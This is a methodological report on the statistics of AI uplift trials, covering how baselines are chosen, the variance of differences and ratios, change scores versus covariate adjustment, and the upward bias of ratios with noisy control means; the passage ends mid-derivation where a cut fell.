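# Statistical pitfalls of scoring AI uplift relative to a baseline

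## What an uplift study measures and how its result is expressed

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the system (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), give both arms the same tasks, and compare their performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and others with software, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences.

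*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks on their own. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and 77 could use the internet plus large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from three companies. The researchers recorded who completed each task, how long they took, and how far the rest got.

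Common outcomes include success rates, completion times and rubric scores, which graders award against a list of criteria. Anthropic used a rubric in a trial described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety document that accompanies those models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which graders then marked.

No trial can observe an individual's uplift, because the same person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. Random assignment, however, creates two groups that differ only by chance at the start, so the difference between their average scores estimates the causal effect of access to AI. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. One possible estimand is the difference between the average score if everyone in a population had the AI and the average score if nobody did. Another is the ratio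 of those two averages.

### Why researchers compare with a baseline

The AI arm's score is hard to interpret alone. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to carry out a common laboratory procedure, with two attempts each and some help from staff when they got stuck. Four of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded in the end. For complete novices 80% sounds like a great deal of help from the AI, until one learns that two or three of the five with only the internet succeeded as well. (The paper gives a total of three, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two.)

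Developers make the same point about risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) treats the risk from AI as its improvement over existing resources, a design principle it adopted because the internet already holds much of the relevant information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. An AI that repeats what a user could have found with a search engine in the same time provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

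### The dispute over the word "uplift"

Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means and whether to use the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that it presupposes an improvement, which may bias how researchers design and report their studies. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. It also reports that institutions use "uplift" differently: the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute to the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, to changes in a model's own performance between versions. Paskov and colleagues keep the term because it is established in AI policy, but they call it a misnomer because some uplift studies find no increase.

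Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the notion of uplift poorly defined in general, and for their own purposes reserve "real uplift" for cases where AI raises an untrained person's practical skill to the point of competent performance. Because this definition uses a threshold, a novice who improves from 10 points to 40 on a task where competence begins at 70 shows no uplift, even though definitions based on averages would count a large gain. For statistical purposes, the easiest definition to work with is the broad and neutral one, in which uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated condition without it. This change can be negative.

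### What serves as the baseline

The stated condition supplies the baseline, the score with which researchers compare the AI result. (Usage varies here too. Paskov and colleagues say "control condition" for the comparison group inside a study and keep "baseline" for reference points that people use across studies or over time, while other writers mean a measurement taken before the study begins.)

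A concurrent control arm is the strongest baseline, because its members face the same tasks and graders over the same period. The result still depends on what researchers let the control arm use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One of their interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so an assistant's uplift over a plain text editor differs from its uplift over the tools people already had. Keeping AI out of the control arm also takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control arm still reported occasionally using AI tools.

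A participant's own earlier score can also serve as the baseline. Researchers test people, give them the AI, test them again and subtract the first score from the second to get a change score. Practice, fatigue or an easier second test will also affect this score, and researchers cannot separate those effects from the AI's without a control group that takes both tests.

Other designs compare work on the same tasks with and without AI, often by the same people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with one of its two cohorts. Ten participants from non-STEM fields alternated between AI and no AI on successive tasks, in a fixed rather than random pattern, so each person's general ability affected both sides of the comparison. The other cohort, 47 people with STEM backgrounds, had separate AI and no-AI arms.

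Using results from earlier studies as the baseline costs less than recruiting a new comparison group. Anthropic set its threshold on a virology question set at 22.1%, the experts' average score in an earlier study. For another question set, it compared answers with those that novices, intermediates and experts had given in the summer of 2024. But participants are not randomly assigned to the earlier and current groups, and the earlier group may have worked under different rules. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, for instance, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time.

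The weakest baseline is a person's guess about how they would have done without AI. Hong and colleagues collected something close to this when they asked participants how useful LLMs were or would have been. Between week 2 and week 8, belief that LLMs would have helped rose in the control arm, while belief that they had helped fell in the AI arm. An uplift figure based on these beliefs would have depended on which arm the researchers asked and in which week.

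### A running example, and how noisy its baseline is

Suppose a study has ten people in each arm, and graders score their work on a rubric from 0 to 100. The control arm averages 25 points and the AI arm averages 60. The standard deviation within each arm, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 20 points. These numbers are invented but close to those in Anthropic's trial, where groups of 8 to 10 people averaged 25% without AI and 63% with Claude Opus 4.

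Another ten people in the control arm would not average exactly 25. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show over many repetitions of the study. For the mean of *n* people whose scores have standard deviation *s*, it is

standard error = *s* ÷ √*n* = 20 ÷ √10 ≈ 6.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range, built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With ten people the range extends about 2.26 standard errors to either side, so the control mean of 25 comes with an interval from roughly 11 to 39, and the AI mean of 60 with one from roughly 46 to 74. (These are approximations. Scores cannot fall below 0, so a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 20 implies a somewhat lopsided distribution.)

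Both means have a standard error of 6.3 points, but the control mean is noisier relative to its size. This relative noise is measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the mean (or, for individual scores, the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is 6.3 ÷ 25 = 0.25 for the control arm and 6.3 ÷ 60 = 0.11 for the AI arm. An uncertainty of about a quarter of the control mean matters little for subtraction but a good deal for division, where a noisy denominator also distorts the result.

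### Six ways to state one result

In this report, *A* is the mean score in the AI arm, *C* is the mean score in the control arm, *M* is the maximum score, and *s* is the standard deviation within the arms. When the outcome is success or failure, *a* and *c* are the success rates in the AI and control arms.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | If AI changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift difference | *A* − *C* | 35 points | 0 |
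| Uplift ratio | *A* ÷ *C* | 2.4 | 1 |
| Log ratio | ln(*A* ÷ *C*) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)] | 4.5, if 60% and 25% were success rates | 1 |
| Share of the gap closed | (*A* − *C*) ÷ (*M* − *C*) | 47% | 0 |
| Standardised difference | (*A* − *C*) ÷ *s* | 1.75 | 0 |

The difference keeps the units of the outcome, such as points, percentage points or days. When the outcome is a time, a negative difference means the AI arm was faster. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, the AI arm succeeded at one task about six days earlier. The ratio has no units, and statisticians call a ratio of success rates the risk ratio. In very small studies, one participant's result can change the ratio a lot. If two of the five Los Alamos controls succeeded, the ratio is 2, and if three did, it is 1.33.

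Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio puts doubling and halving equally far from zero, at +0.69 and −0.69. The plain ratio puts them at 2 and 0.5, which are not equally far from 1. The logarithm also turns division into subtraction, because ln(*A* ÷ *C*) = ln *A* − ln *C*, which makes standard errors easier to calculate.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Success rates of 60% and 25% correspond to odds of 1.5 and 0.33, so the odds ratio is 4.5, while the risk ratio (60% divided by 25%) is 2.4. When both ratios exceed 1, the odds ratio is larger, and the gap narrows as success becomes rare. Hong and colleagues found that 4 of 77 people in the AI arm and 5 of 76 in the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79 and the odds ratio is 0.78, so the choice between them hardly matters in that study.

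Zhang and colleagues' study describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but the confidence interval given with this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4.

Researchers who express uplift as the share of a gap closed must choose where the gap ends. Zhang and colleagues report average scores on one virology test of 0.051 for controls, 0.277 for novices with LLMs and 0.222 for experts. AI access closed 24% of the gap between the controls and a perfect score of 1, but 132% of the gap between the controls and the experts, because the novices with LLMs outscored the experts.

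The standardised difference expresses the gain in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies that use different rubrics. It also depends on who took part. If the participants in the running example had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the same 35-point gain would have given a standardised difference of 3.5 rather than 1.75.

### From differences to ratios

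OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in January 2024, reported its results as differences in score between groups. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks. Graders marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had AI help. On accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

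None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could fairly easily have produced gaps of that size. OpenAI tested every measure, task and group separately and corrected for the number of tests, which makes it harder for any single result to reach significance. It noted in a footnote that a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been significant. It also acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference. The contrast between 0.88 and 0.25 does not show that experts gain more from AI than students do, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students used the standard one.

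Later trials often give a ratio as their main result. Anthropic put the uplift from Claude Opus 4 at 2.53× and from Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.70×. Hong and colleagues reported risk ratios, including an estimate of 1.42 for a typical task of the kind they studied, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect and a negative effect. A ratio is easy to quote and seems to allow comparison between studies with different scales, but it doesn't show how high the scores were. A rise from 25 points to 60 and a rise from 2.5 points to 6 are both an uplift of 2.4. A difference in points, such as the 0.88 in OpenAI's study, doesn't show the size of the gain relative to the baseline, which would be an uplift of 1.44 if the control arm averaged 2 and 1.15 if it averaged 6.

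## How subtracting or dividing by a baseline changes the variance

The control arm's mean is an estimate, so any result that researchers calculate from it carries some of its random error. The amount depends on whether they subtract this baseline or divide by it. The calculations use the variance, which is the square of the standard error (or, for individual scores, of the standard deviation), because the variances of independent quantities add up and their standard errors do not.

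### Subtracting the control mean

When the two arms consist of different people, a lucky draw in one has no bearing on the other. The variance of the uplift difference is then a simple sum:

variance of (*A* − *C*) = (standard error of *A*)² + (standard error of *C*)².

The terms are added because an error in the control mean shifts the difference by as much as an equal error in the AI mean, but in the opposite direction, and squaring removes the direction. In the running example, each mean has a standard error of 6.3 points, or a variance of 40. The difference therefore has a variance of 80, half from each arm, and a standard error of 8.9 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 35-point uplift runs from about 16 to 54.

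The formula does not include the two means, so if the task had been easier and both arms had scored 20 points higher with the same spread, the standard error would still be 8.9. But a researcher who treated the control mean of 25 as a known constant would leave out half the variance and report a standard error of 6.3.

### Dividing by the control mean

For a ratio, the size of the means matters a great deal. It is easiest to see this with the log ratio, which is again a subtraction, ln *A* − ln *C*. A small error in a mean changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the mean. If the control mean of 25 is wrong by 2.5 points, its logarithm is wrong by about 0.1. The same 2.5-point error in the AI mean of 60 changes that logarithm by only about 0.04. The standard error of each logarithm is therefore approximately the coefficient of variation of the mean, and the variances add as before:

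variance of ln(*A* ÷ *C*) ≈ (standard error of *A* ÷ *A*)² + (standard error of *C* ÷ *C*)².

This is an application of the delta method, which approximates a curve with a straight line near the estimate. In the running example, the AI arm contributes 0.011 to the variance and the control arm contributes 0.064, about 85% of the total. The total is 0.075, which gives a standard error of 0.27. If the control mean were half as large and its standard error stayed the same, the control arm's term would quadruple to 0.256 and make up 96% of the total.

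Multiplying 0.27 by the ratio gives an approximate standard error of 0.66 for the uplift ratio of 2.4. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives the same formula with an extra term for cases where the numerator and denominator are correlated, and warns that it fails when a noisy denominator comes close to zero. He also points out that a percentage change is a ratio. Reporting "140% higher" instead of "2.4 times" does not help, because the two differ only by a constant.

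A control success rate *c* among *n* people has variance *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*, so it contributes (1 − *c*) ÷ (*nc*) to the variance of the log ratio. With ten people per arm and success rates of 60% in the treatment arm and 25% in the control arm, the control arm accounts for 44% of the variance of the difference but 82% of the variance of the log ratio.

### How many people to put in each arm

A study that estimates a ratio should recruit more controls than AI users, because the control arm contributes most of the noise in the ratio. The variance of the log ratio is lowest when the size of each arm is proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean. In the running example, these values are 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 for the control arm and 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33 for the AI arm, which gives 2.4 controls for every AI user. The variance of the difference is lowest when the size of each arm is proportional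 to its standard deviation alone, so arms with equal standard deviations should be the same size.

| Split of 20 participants | Variance of the log ratio | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 control, 10 AI | 0.075 | 8.9 points |
| 14 control, 6 AI | 0.064 | 9.8 points |

The uneven split reduces the variance of the log ratio by about 14%. An equal split would need 23 or 24 people to match that. But the uneven split also raises the variance of the difference by 19%, so researchers have to decide before they recruit whether the log ratio or the difference is their main result.

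Researchers also have to guess the result in advance, because when scores in the two arms are equally spread, the best ratio of control to AI participants equals the uplift ratio. If the AI makes no difference, equal arms would have been best for estimating both the difference and the ratio. An AI arm of six also gives a poor estimate of how widely AI users' scores vary. Since the gain is modest, there is good reason to choose a milder imbalance than the formula gives.

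### Subtracting a participant's own earlier score

In a randomised trial, researchers can also test everyone before assigning them to the arms, and then compare the arms' average change in score. Subtracting the earlier score can reduce noise by removing differences in ability that existed from the start, but it also adds the earlier score's own noise, from things like lucky guesses or a bad day.

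The balance depends on *r*, the correlation between earlier and later scores within an arm, which is 1 if the earlier score predicts the later one perfectly and 0 if it does not predict it at all. If both sets of scores have standard deviation *s*, then

variance of a change score = *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2(1 − *r*)*s*².

The later score alone has variance *s*², so subtraction reduces the variance only if 2(1 − *r*) is below 1, which requires *r* to be above 0.5. Covariate adjustment uses the earlier score as a predictor in a regression and subtracts only the fitted multiple of it, which leaves a variance of (1 − *r*²)*s*². The table shows each variance as a multiple of *s*², with the resulting standard error of the uplift difference in the running example in brackets.

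| Correlation | Later score alone | Change score | Covariate adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 (8.9 points) | 1.40 (10.6 points) | 0.91 (8.5 points) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 (8.9 points) | 1.00 (8.9 points) | 0.75 (7.7 points) |
| 0.7 | 1.00 (8.9 points) | 0.60 (6.9 points) | 0.51 (6.4 points) |

When the correlation between first and final scores is 0.3, a study that uses change scores needs 14 people per arm to match the precision of one that compares only final scores with 10 per arm. At 0.7, it needs only 6. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 are common in medical trials where patients rate their own health, and in that range change scores gain or lose little precision. An uplift study may well have a lower correlation if the first test is short or covers different skills from the main task.

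The calculation is different when each person does comparable work both with and without AI, and the no-AI score is itself the baseline. Any positive correlation then reduces the noise, because there is no separate control arm to compare with. If ten people worked under both conditions and their scores had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average difference would be 4.9 points, compared with 8.9 for two separate groups of ten. The log ratio benefits too, and its variance would fall from 0.075 to about 0.038. (Both figures assume that practice on the first task does not affect the second.)

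### The argument for covariate adjustment

The statistician Stephen Senn has argued for decades that randomised trials should not use change scores. Senn (2020), in *Being Just about Adjustment*, begins with what a treatment can affect. It can change the later scores but not the earlier ones, so the quantity of interest is the difference between the arms at the end. An earlier score is useful only because it helps predict the later one. On this view all three methods estimate the same thing and differ only in *b*, the fraction of the arms' earlier difference that they subtract:

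estimate = (difference in later means) − *b* × (difference in earlier means).

Setting *b* to 0 ignores the earlier scores, and setting it to 1 gives the change-score result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise treats the change score as covariate adjustment with the slope fixed at 1. Ordinary covariate adjustment, or analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), estimates *b* from the data as the slope of the line that best predicts later scores from earlier ones within the arms. When the earlier and later scores have equal spread, this slope equals the correlation *r*.

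Senn's proof that this choice is best takes only a few lines. Subtracting *b* times the earlier score leaves two parts: whatever the earlier score could not predict, and (*r* − *b*) times the earlier score. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add to

[(1 − *r*²) + (*r* − *b*)²] × *s*².

The second term is a square, so it can only add variance, and it is zero when *b* equals *r*. Setting *b* to 0 or 1 gives the formulas for the other two methods.

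Adjustment also corrects for unlucky assignment. Suppose that in the running example the AI arm had averaged 20 on an earlier test and the control arm 24, and that the slope is 0.6. The later scores alone give an uplift of 35 points. Change scores add the full 4 points by which the AI arm started behind, for an uplift of 39. Adjustment adds only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, for an uplift of 37.4. Change scores overcorrect because part of the 4-point gap was luck that would have disappeared anyway. The same luck also links change scores to earlier scores. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the two are correlated, usually negatively.

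Senn illustrated this with 1,000 simulated asthma trials in which the treatment improved a measure of lung function by 200 mL and the correlation was 0.6. When he analysed only the later measurements, 949 of the 95% intervals contained the true value, close to the expected 950. But trials tended to underestimate the benefit when the treated patients started with worse lung function, and to overestimate it when they started with better. Analysing change scores reversed this pattern, and adjusting for the earlier measurement removed it. A method can therefore be right on average and still be predictably wrong for a particular trial whose starting imbalance is known. For the same reason, *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* recommends adjusting for the earlier score even when the arms look balanced.

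Estimating the slope adds some variance, which Senn considers small once a trial has even a modest number of patients. Some uplift studies are smaller than that. With ten people per arm and normally distributed scores, estimating the slope raises the variance by about 6%. Adjusting for the earlier score is then slightly less precise than ignoring it if the correlation is below about 0.25, and slightly less precise than using change scores if the correlation is above about 0.88. Between those values, adjustment is the most precise of the three methods.

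Adjustment, unlike subtraction, works even when the earlier measure has different units from the outcome. A researcher cannot subtract years of laboratory experience from a rubric score, but can use that experience to predict the score. This is useful in uplift studies because giving participants the real task as a first test would teach them how to do it.

Adjustment can also improve a ratio. *A Robust Score Test in G-computation for Covariate Adjustment* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fits a regression and predicts every participant's score twice, first as if everyone were in the treatment arm and then as if everyone were in the control arm. Researchers average each set of predictions and take the difference or ratio of the two averages. In the example with the unlucky assignment, the adjusted means are 61.2 and 23.8, so the uplift ratio is 2.57 instead of 2.4.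 The gain in precision is a little smaller than for a difference, because chance variation in participants' overall ability cancels out of a difference but not out of a ratio. At a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the log ratio falls by about 42%, compared with 49% for the difference. The paper notes that European and American drug regulators recommend covariate adjustment, but that the usual tests and intervals can be unreliable in small samples.

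A researcher with three defensible estimates of 35, 37.4 and 39 may be tempted to report the most impressive one. *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements* says researchers should name their method in the trial protocol, not choose it after seeing which result is significant.

### Percentage change from each person's baseline

Some researchers also divide each participant's change by that participant's earlier score. Vickers (2001), in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, compared this method with the other three in a hypothetical trial of 100 pain patients, half of them treated. Average pain, which patients marked along a line, was 50 mm before treatment. Afterwards it was 50 mm in the control group and 45 mm in the treated group. The standard deviation was 10 mm throughout. Vickers calculated each method's statistical power, the chance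 that a trial will detect a real effect, using a formula for the first three methods in the table below and 1,000 simulated trials at each correlation for percentage change.

| Method | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.65 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later score alone | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Change score | 50.7% | 59.2% | 70.5% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| Covariate adjustment | 72.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 90.8% | 98.6% |
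| Percentage change | 45.1% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 82.7% | 97.1% |
| Percentage change, with spread and effect doubled | 18% | 24% | 33% | 45% | 63% |

Adjustment had the most power at every correlation. Vickers concluded that percentage change had the least, but this is true only up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that, percentage change had more power than the later score alone, though never more than the plain change score. The last row is stronger evidence against percentage change. When Vickers doubled both the standard deviations and the treatment effect, the power of percentage change fell sharply, while the power of the other three methods stayed the same.

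Percentage change did badly because it divides each patient's change by a noisy baseline score. A 10 mm fall in pain is 20% for someone who started at 50 and 40% for someone who started at 25, so the same benefit looks different from person to person. This artificial variation increases with the spread of starting scores. Division can also skew the results even when the original scores are normally distributed, and it does not correct for a chance imbalance in baseline scores between the arms.

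Vickers expected critics to call his test unfair to percentage change because it gave every treated patient the same average benefit in millimetres. He repeated it with a treatment that reduced pain by an average of 10% of its starting level, which should favour percentage change. The plain change score still gave the stronger statistical result in about 65% of 1,000 simulated trials.

Percentage change is likely to work less well in uplift studies with novices than in the pain trial. The standard deviation of starting scores was 20% of the mean in Vickers's main simulation and 40% in the doubled version, but it is 80% of the control mean in the running example. A 40-point improvement would be a gain of 2,000% for someone who started at 2 points, 100% for someone who started at 40, and undefined for someone who started at 0. Vickers advises analysing the scores with covariate adjustment first,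 then converting the result into a percentage using the average starting score. In the example with the unlucky assignment, dividing 37.4 points by the overall starting average of 22 gives a gain of 170%.

### When researchers did not randomise the groups

The case against change scores is strongest in randomised trials and much less clear when people choose whether to use AI. Suppose programmers who adopted an AI tool averaged 50 on an earlier test and 70 on a later one, while those who did not adopt it averaged 40 and then 45. Change scores give an uplift of 20 − 5 = 15 points. Adjusting for the earlier score with a slope of 0.6 gives 25 − 0.6 × 10 = 19 points.

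Statisticians call this kind of disagreement Lord's paradox, after an example that Frederick Lord published in 1967. In the version that Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) give in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, a university weighs its students in September and again in June. Neither the boys' average weight nor the girls' has changed. One statistician compares the changes and finds no effect of the dining halls' food and no difference between the sexes. Another adjusts for September weight and finds that the boys gained significantly more than the girls. Both calculations are correct. If a boy and a girl weigh the same in September, he is probably light for a boy and she is probably heavy for a girl, so by June each is likely to have moved towards the average for their own sex.

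*Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited* (Senn, 2006) gives formulas that show when each method is right. Change scores are right if the whole starting gap would have remained without treatment, and adjustment is right if the fraction that would have remained equals the slope. For the programmers, the right method therefore depends on whether the adopters' 10-point lead would have stayed at 10 points without the AI tool or shrunk to 6. The data cannot settle this, because nobody observed the adopters without the tool.

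How people came to be in each group can suggest whether to adjust for the baseline or use change scores. If a manager had given the tool to whoever scored highest on the earlier test, part of their lead on that test would have been luck, and adjustment would be right. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, agrees that researchers must use adjustment here and in randomised studies. But for groups that already existed, Van Breukelen finds change scores less biased and recommends two control groups and two baseline measurements.

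Change scores are easiest to justify when lasting ability determines both who adopts the tool and how well they score. A short pre-test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for the pre-test score removes only part of the adopters' advantage. Subtracting it removes all of the advantage if ability affects both tests equally. *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) discusses Kim and Steiner's analysis of assignment based on unobserved ability, and notes that choosing between adjustment and subtraction is harder if the pre-test score also influences who gets the treatment. *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (2013) shows that correcting for measurement error does not avoid this choice, because the correction leads back to adjustment if researchers assume the groups did not truly differ at the start, and to change scores if they assume they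 did.

Senn doubts that the conditions for change scores are ever met in practice. People's underlying abilities develop at different rates, so even a perfect measure of earlier ability would not predict later ability exactly. He challenged readers to design an experiment in which change scores gave a valid causal answer and adjustment did not. When groups differ at the start, he thinks adjustment will often be biased and change scores almost certainly will be.

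*Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies* (2021) says that change scores and baseline adjustment answer different questions, but Tennant and colleagues argue that both can estimate the same effect and tend to be wrong in opposite directions. They simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6.0 kg. Change scores gave 0.0 kg. Adjustment gave 6.0 kg when the starting weights contained no measurement error, 7.8 kg when they did, and 7.0 kg when the researchers averaged two noisy measurements. Change scores failed here because sex went on affecting weight during the simulated year, so the result does not show that they always fail. The overestimate from adjustment matters for uplift studies because, if AI users were more able to begin with, adjusting for one short test will tend to exaggerate what the AI did for them.

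Researchers who cannot decide between the methods can report both. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) proves that under fairly mild conditions, chiefly a slope below 1, the true effect lies between the two estimates if either method's assumptions hold. For the programmers, that means an uplift between 15 and 19 points, before allowing for sampling error. If neither set of assumptions holds, the true effect could lie outside that range.

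Ding and Li also note that the assumption behind change scores depends on the scale. If both groups of programmers would have gained 5 points without AI, the non-adopters would have improved by 12.5% and the adopters by 10%. Their scores would then have moved in parallel in points but not in logarithms, so a researcher who wants an uplift ratio cannot take logarithms of the scores and rely on the same assumption.

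## Why a noisy denominator distorts a ratio

Random error in the control mean shifts a difference by the same amount in either direction, but it shifts a ratio more when the control mean is too low than when it is too high. The table shows what a study would report in the running example if its control arm scored too low or too high by chance. The true control mean is 25, with a standard error of 6.3, and the AI mean is held at 60.

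| Error in the control mean | Control mean | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors too low | 6.0 | 54.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 too low | 12.4 | 47.6 | 4.86 |
| 1 too low | 18.7 | 41.3 | 3.21 |
| None | 25.0 | 35.0 | 2.40 |
| 1 too high | 31.3 | 28.7 | 1.92 |
| 2 too high | 37.6 | 22.4 | 1.59 |
| 3 too high | 44.0 | 16.0 | 1.36 |

If the control mean is one standard error too low, the ratio is 0.81 too high, but if it is one standard error too high, the ratio is only 0.48 too low. At three standard errors, the ratio is either 7.6 too high or 1.0 too low. The ratio cannot fall below zero however large the control mean gets, but it grows without limit as the control mean shrinks toward zero. With an AI mean of 60, the ratio is 60 when the control mean is 1 and 600 when it is 0.1. If the denominator can also be negative, as an average change score can, a value of −0.1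 gives −600. The ratio therefore approaches no single value as its denominator goes to zero, which Franz identifies as the main problem with ratios.

If the errors in both means are normally distributed, 95% of repetitions of the running example would give a ratio between about 1.5 and 4.9. This range extends 0.9 below the true value of 2.4 and 2.5 above it. About 1 study in 45 would report an uplift of more than 5, and about 1 in 700 would report more than 10.

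A single study is still as likely to underestimate the ratio as to overestimate it. The estimated ratio exceeds 2.4 when the AI mean is more than 2.4 times the control mean. This happens half the time, because *A* − 2.4*C* is symmetric around zero. But the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, which pulls the average up.

### Why the ratio of two normal variables has no mean

The right tail is so heavy that, strictly speaking, the ratio has no average. A very large ratio requires a control mean just above zero. The control mean must fall between 0 and 0.6 for a ratio over 100, and between 0 and 0.3 for a ratio over 200. Each doubling of the ratio halves this range and so roughly halves the probability of landing in it.

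A mean is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. Ratios between 200 and 400 are half as likely as ratios between 100 and 200 but twice as large, so the two ranges add the same amount to the sum. The range from 400 to 800 adds that amount again, as does each doubling after it, so the sum grows without limit. Denominators just below zero produce equally extreme negative ratios, so the mean is undefined rather than infinite. The variance depends on squared values, so each range adds about twice as much to it as the one before, and its sum grows even faster.

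Franz states the general result that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance. The ratio's full distribution is complicated, and Franz refers readers to work on it that George Marsaglia and David Hinkley published in the 1960s and in 1970.

In the most extreme case, the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables centred on zero. Their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal curve with much heavier tails. Averaging Cauchy values does not reduce the noise, because the mean of 100 of them has the same distribution as a single one.

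A comparison of two arms' scores is far from this case because neither mean is close to zero, but dividing one uplift by another can come much closer to it. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the experts' gain in accuracy was 3.5 times the students' gain, but neither gain was statistically significant. If both true gains were zero and had equal standard errors, a ratio of 3.5 or more, or −3.5 or less, would still occur about 18% of the time.

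### When the problem is small enough to ignore

How much this matters depends on how many standard errors the denominator is from zero, which is 1 divided by its coefficient of variation (CV), or about 4 in the running example. A normal variable falls that far below its mean about 4 times in 100,000. The sum is still infinite in theory, but each doubling of the ratio adds only about 0.001 to it, so adding 1 would take roughly a thousand doublings.

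The next table shows how quickly the distortion grows as the CV rises. The third column gives the chance that the measured control mean is less than half its true value, which on its own more than doubles the ratio.

| CV of the control mean | Chance it falls to zero or below | Chance it falls below half its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Practically none | Less than 1 in a million |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
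| 0.33 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 16% |

At a CV of 0.10, a researcher can treat the ratio as an ordinary estimate. At 0.50, about one study in six would report more than twice the true uplift, even if the AI arm were measured perfectly. The running example falls between these values, and its ratio is usable but clearly skewed.

Statisticians deal with the missing mean by leaving out the cases where the denominator is close to zero. Franz calls the resulting mean and variance "pseudo" values, and considers them meaningful only when the denominator's CV is small. Markovic and Wang (2013), in *Estimating the Ratio of Two Functions in a Nonparametric Regression Model*, prove a similar result for a ratio of two noisy signals. The average squared error of their estimate is infinite because its denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. But if they include only cases where the denominator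 exceeds some fixed fraction of its expected value, the average squared error is finite and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of measurements. The excluded cases also become rarer as measurements accumulate, provided that the true signal stays away from zero.

The normal distribution is only an approximation for uplift studies. The control arm's mean score on a rubric from 0 to 100 cannot be negative, and it is zero only if everyone in the arm scores zero. With success rates, everyone in the control arm can plausibly fail, which leaves the ratio undefined. For example, if ten people each have a 25% chance of success, all ten will fail in about 6% of repetitions.

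### The upward bias

Even when the extreme cases are too rare to matter, the average ratio is too high, because underestimating the control mean raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the first table, the ratio is 3.21 when the control mean is one standard error too low and 1.92 when it is one standard error too high. The average of these two ratios is 2.56, about 7% above the true 2.4.

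A general formula takes a few steps. Let *e* be the relative error in the control mean, so that *e* = −0.1 when the mean comes out 10% too low. The study then divides by *C*(1 + *e*) instead of *C*, which multiplies the ratio by 1 ÷ (1 + *e*). For small errors,

1 ÷ (1 + *e*) ≈ 1 − *e* + *e*².

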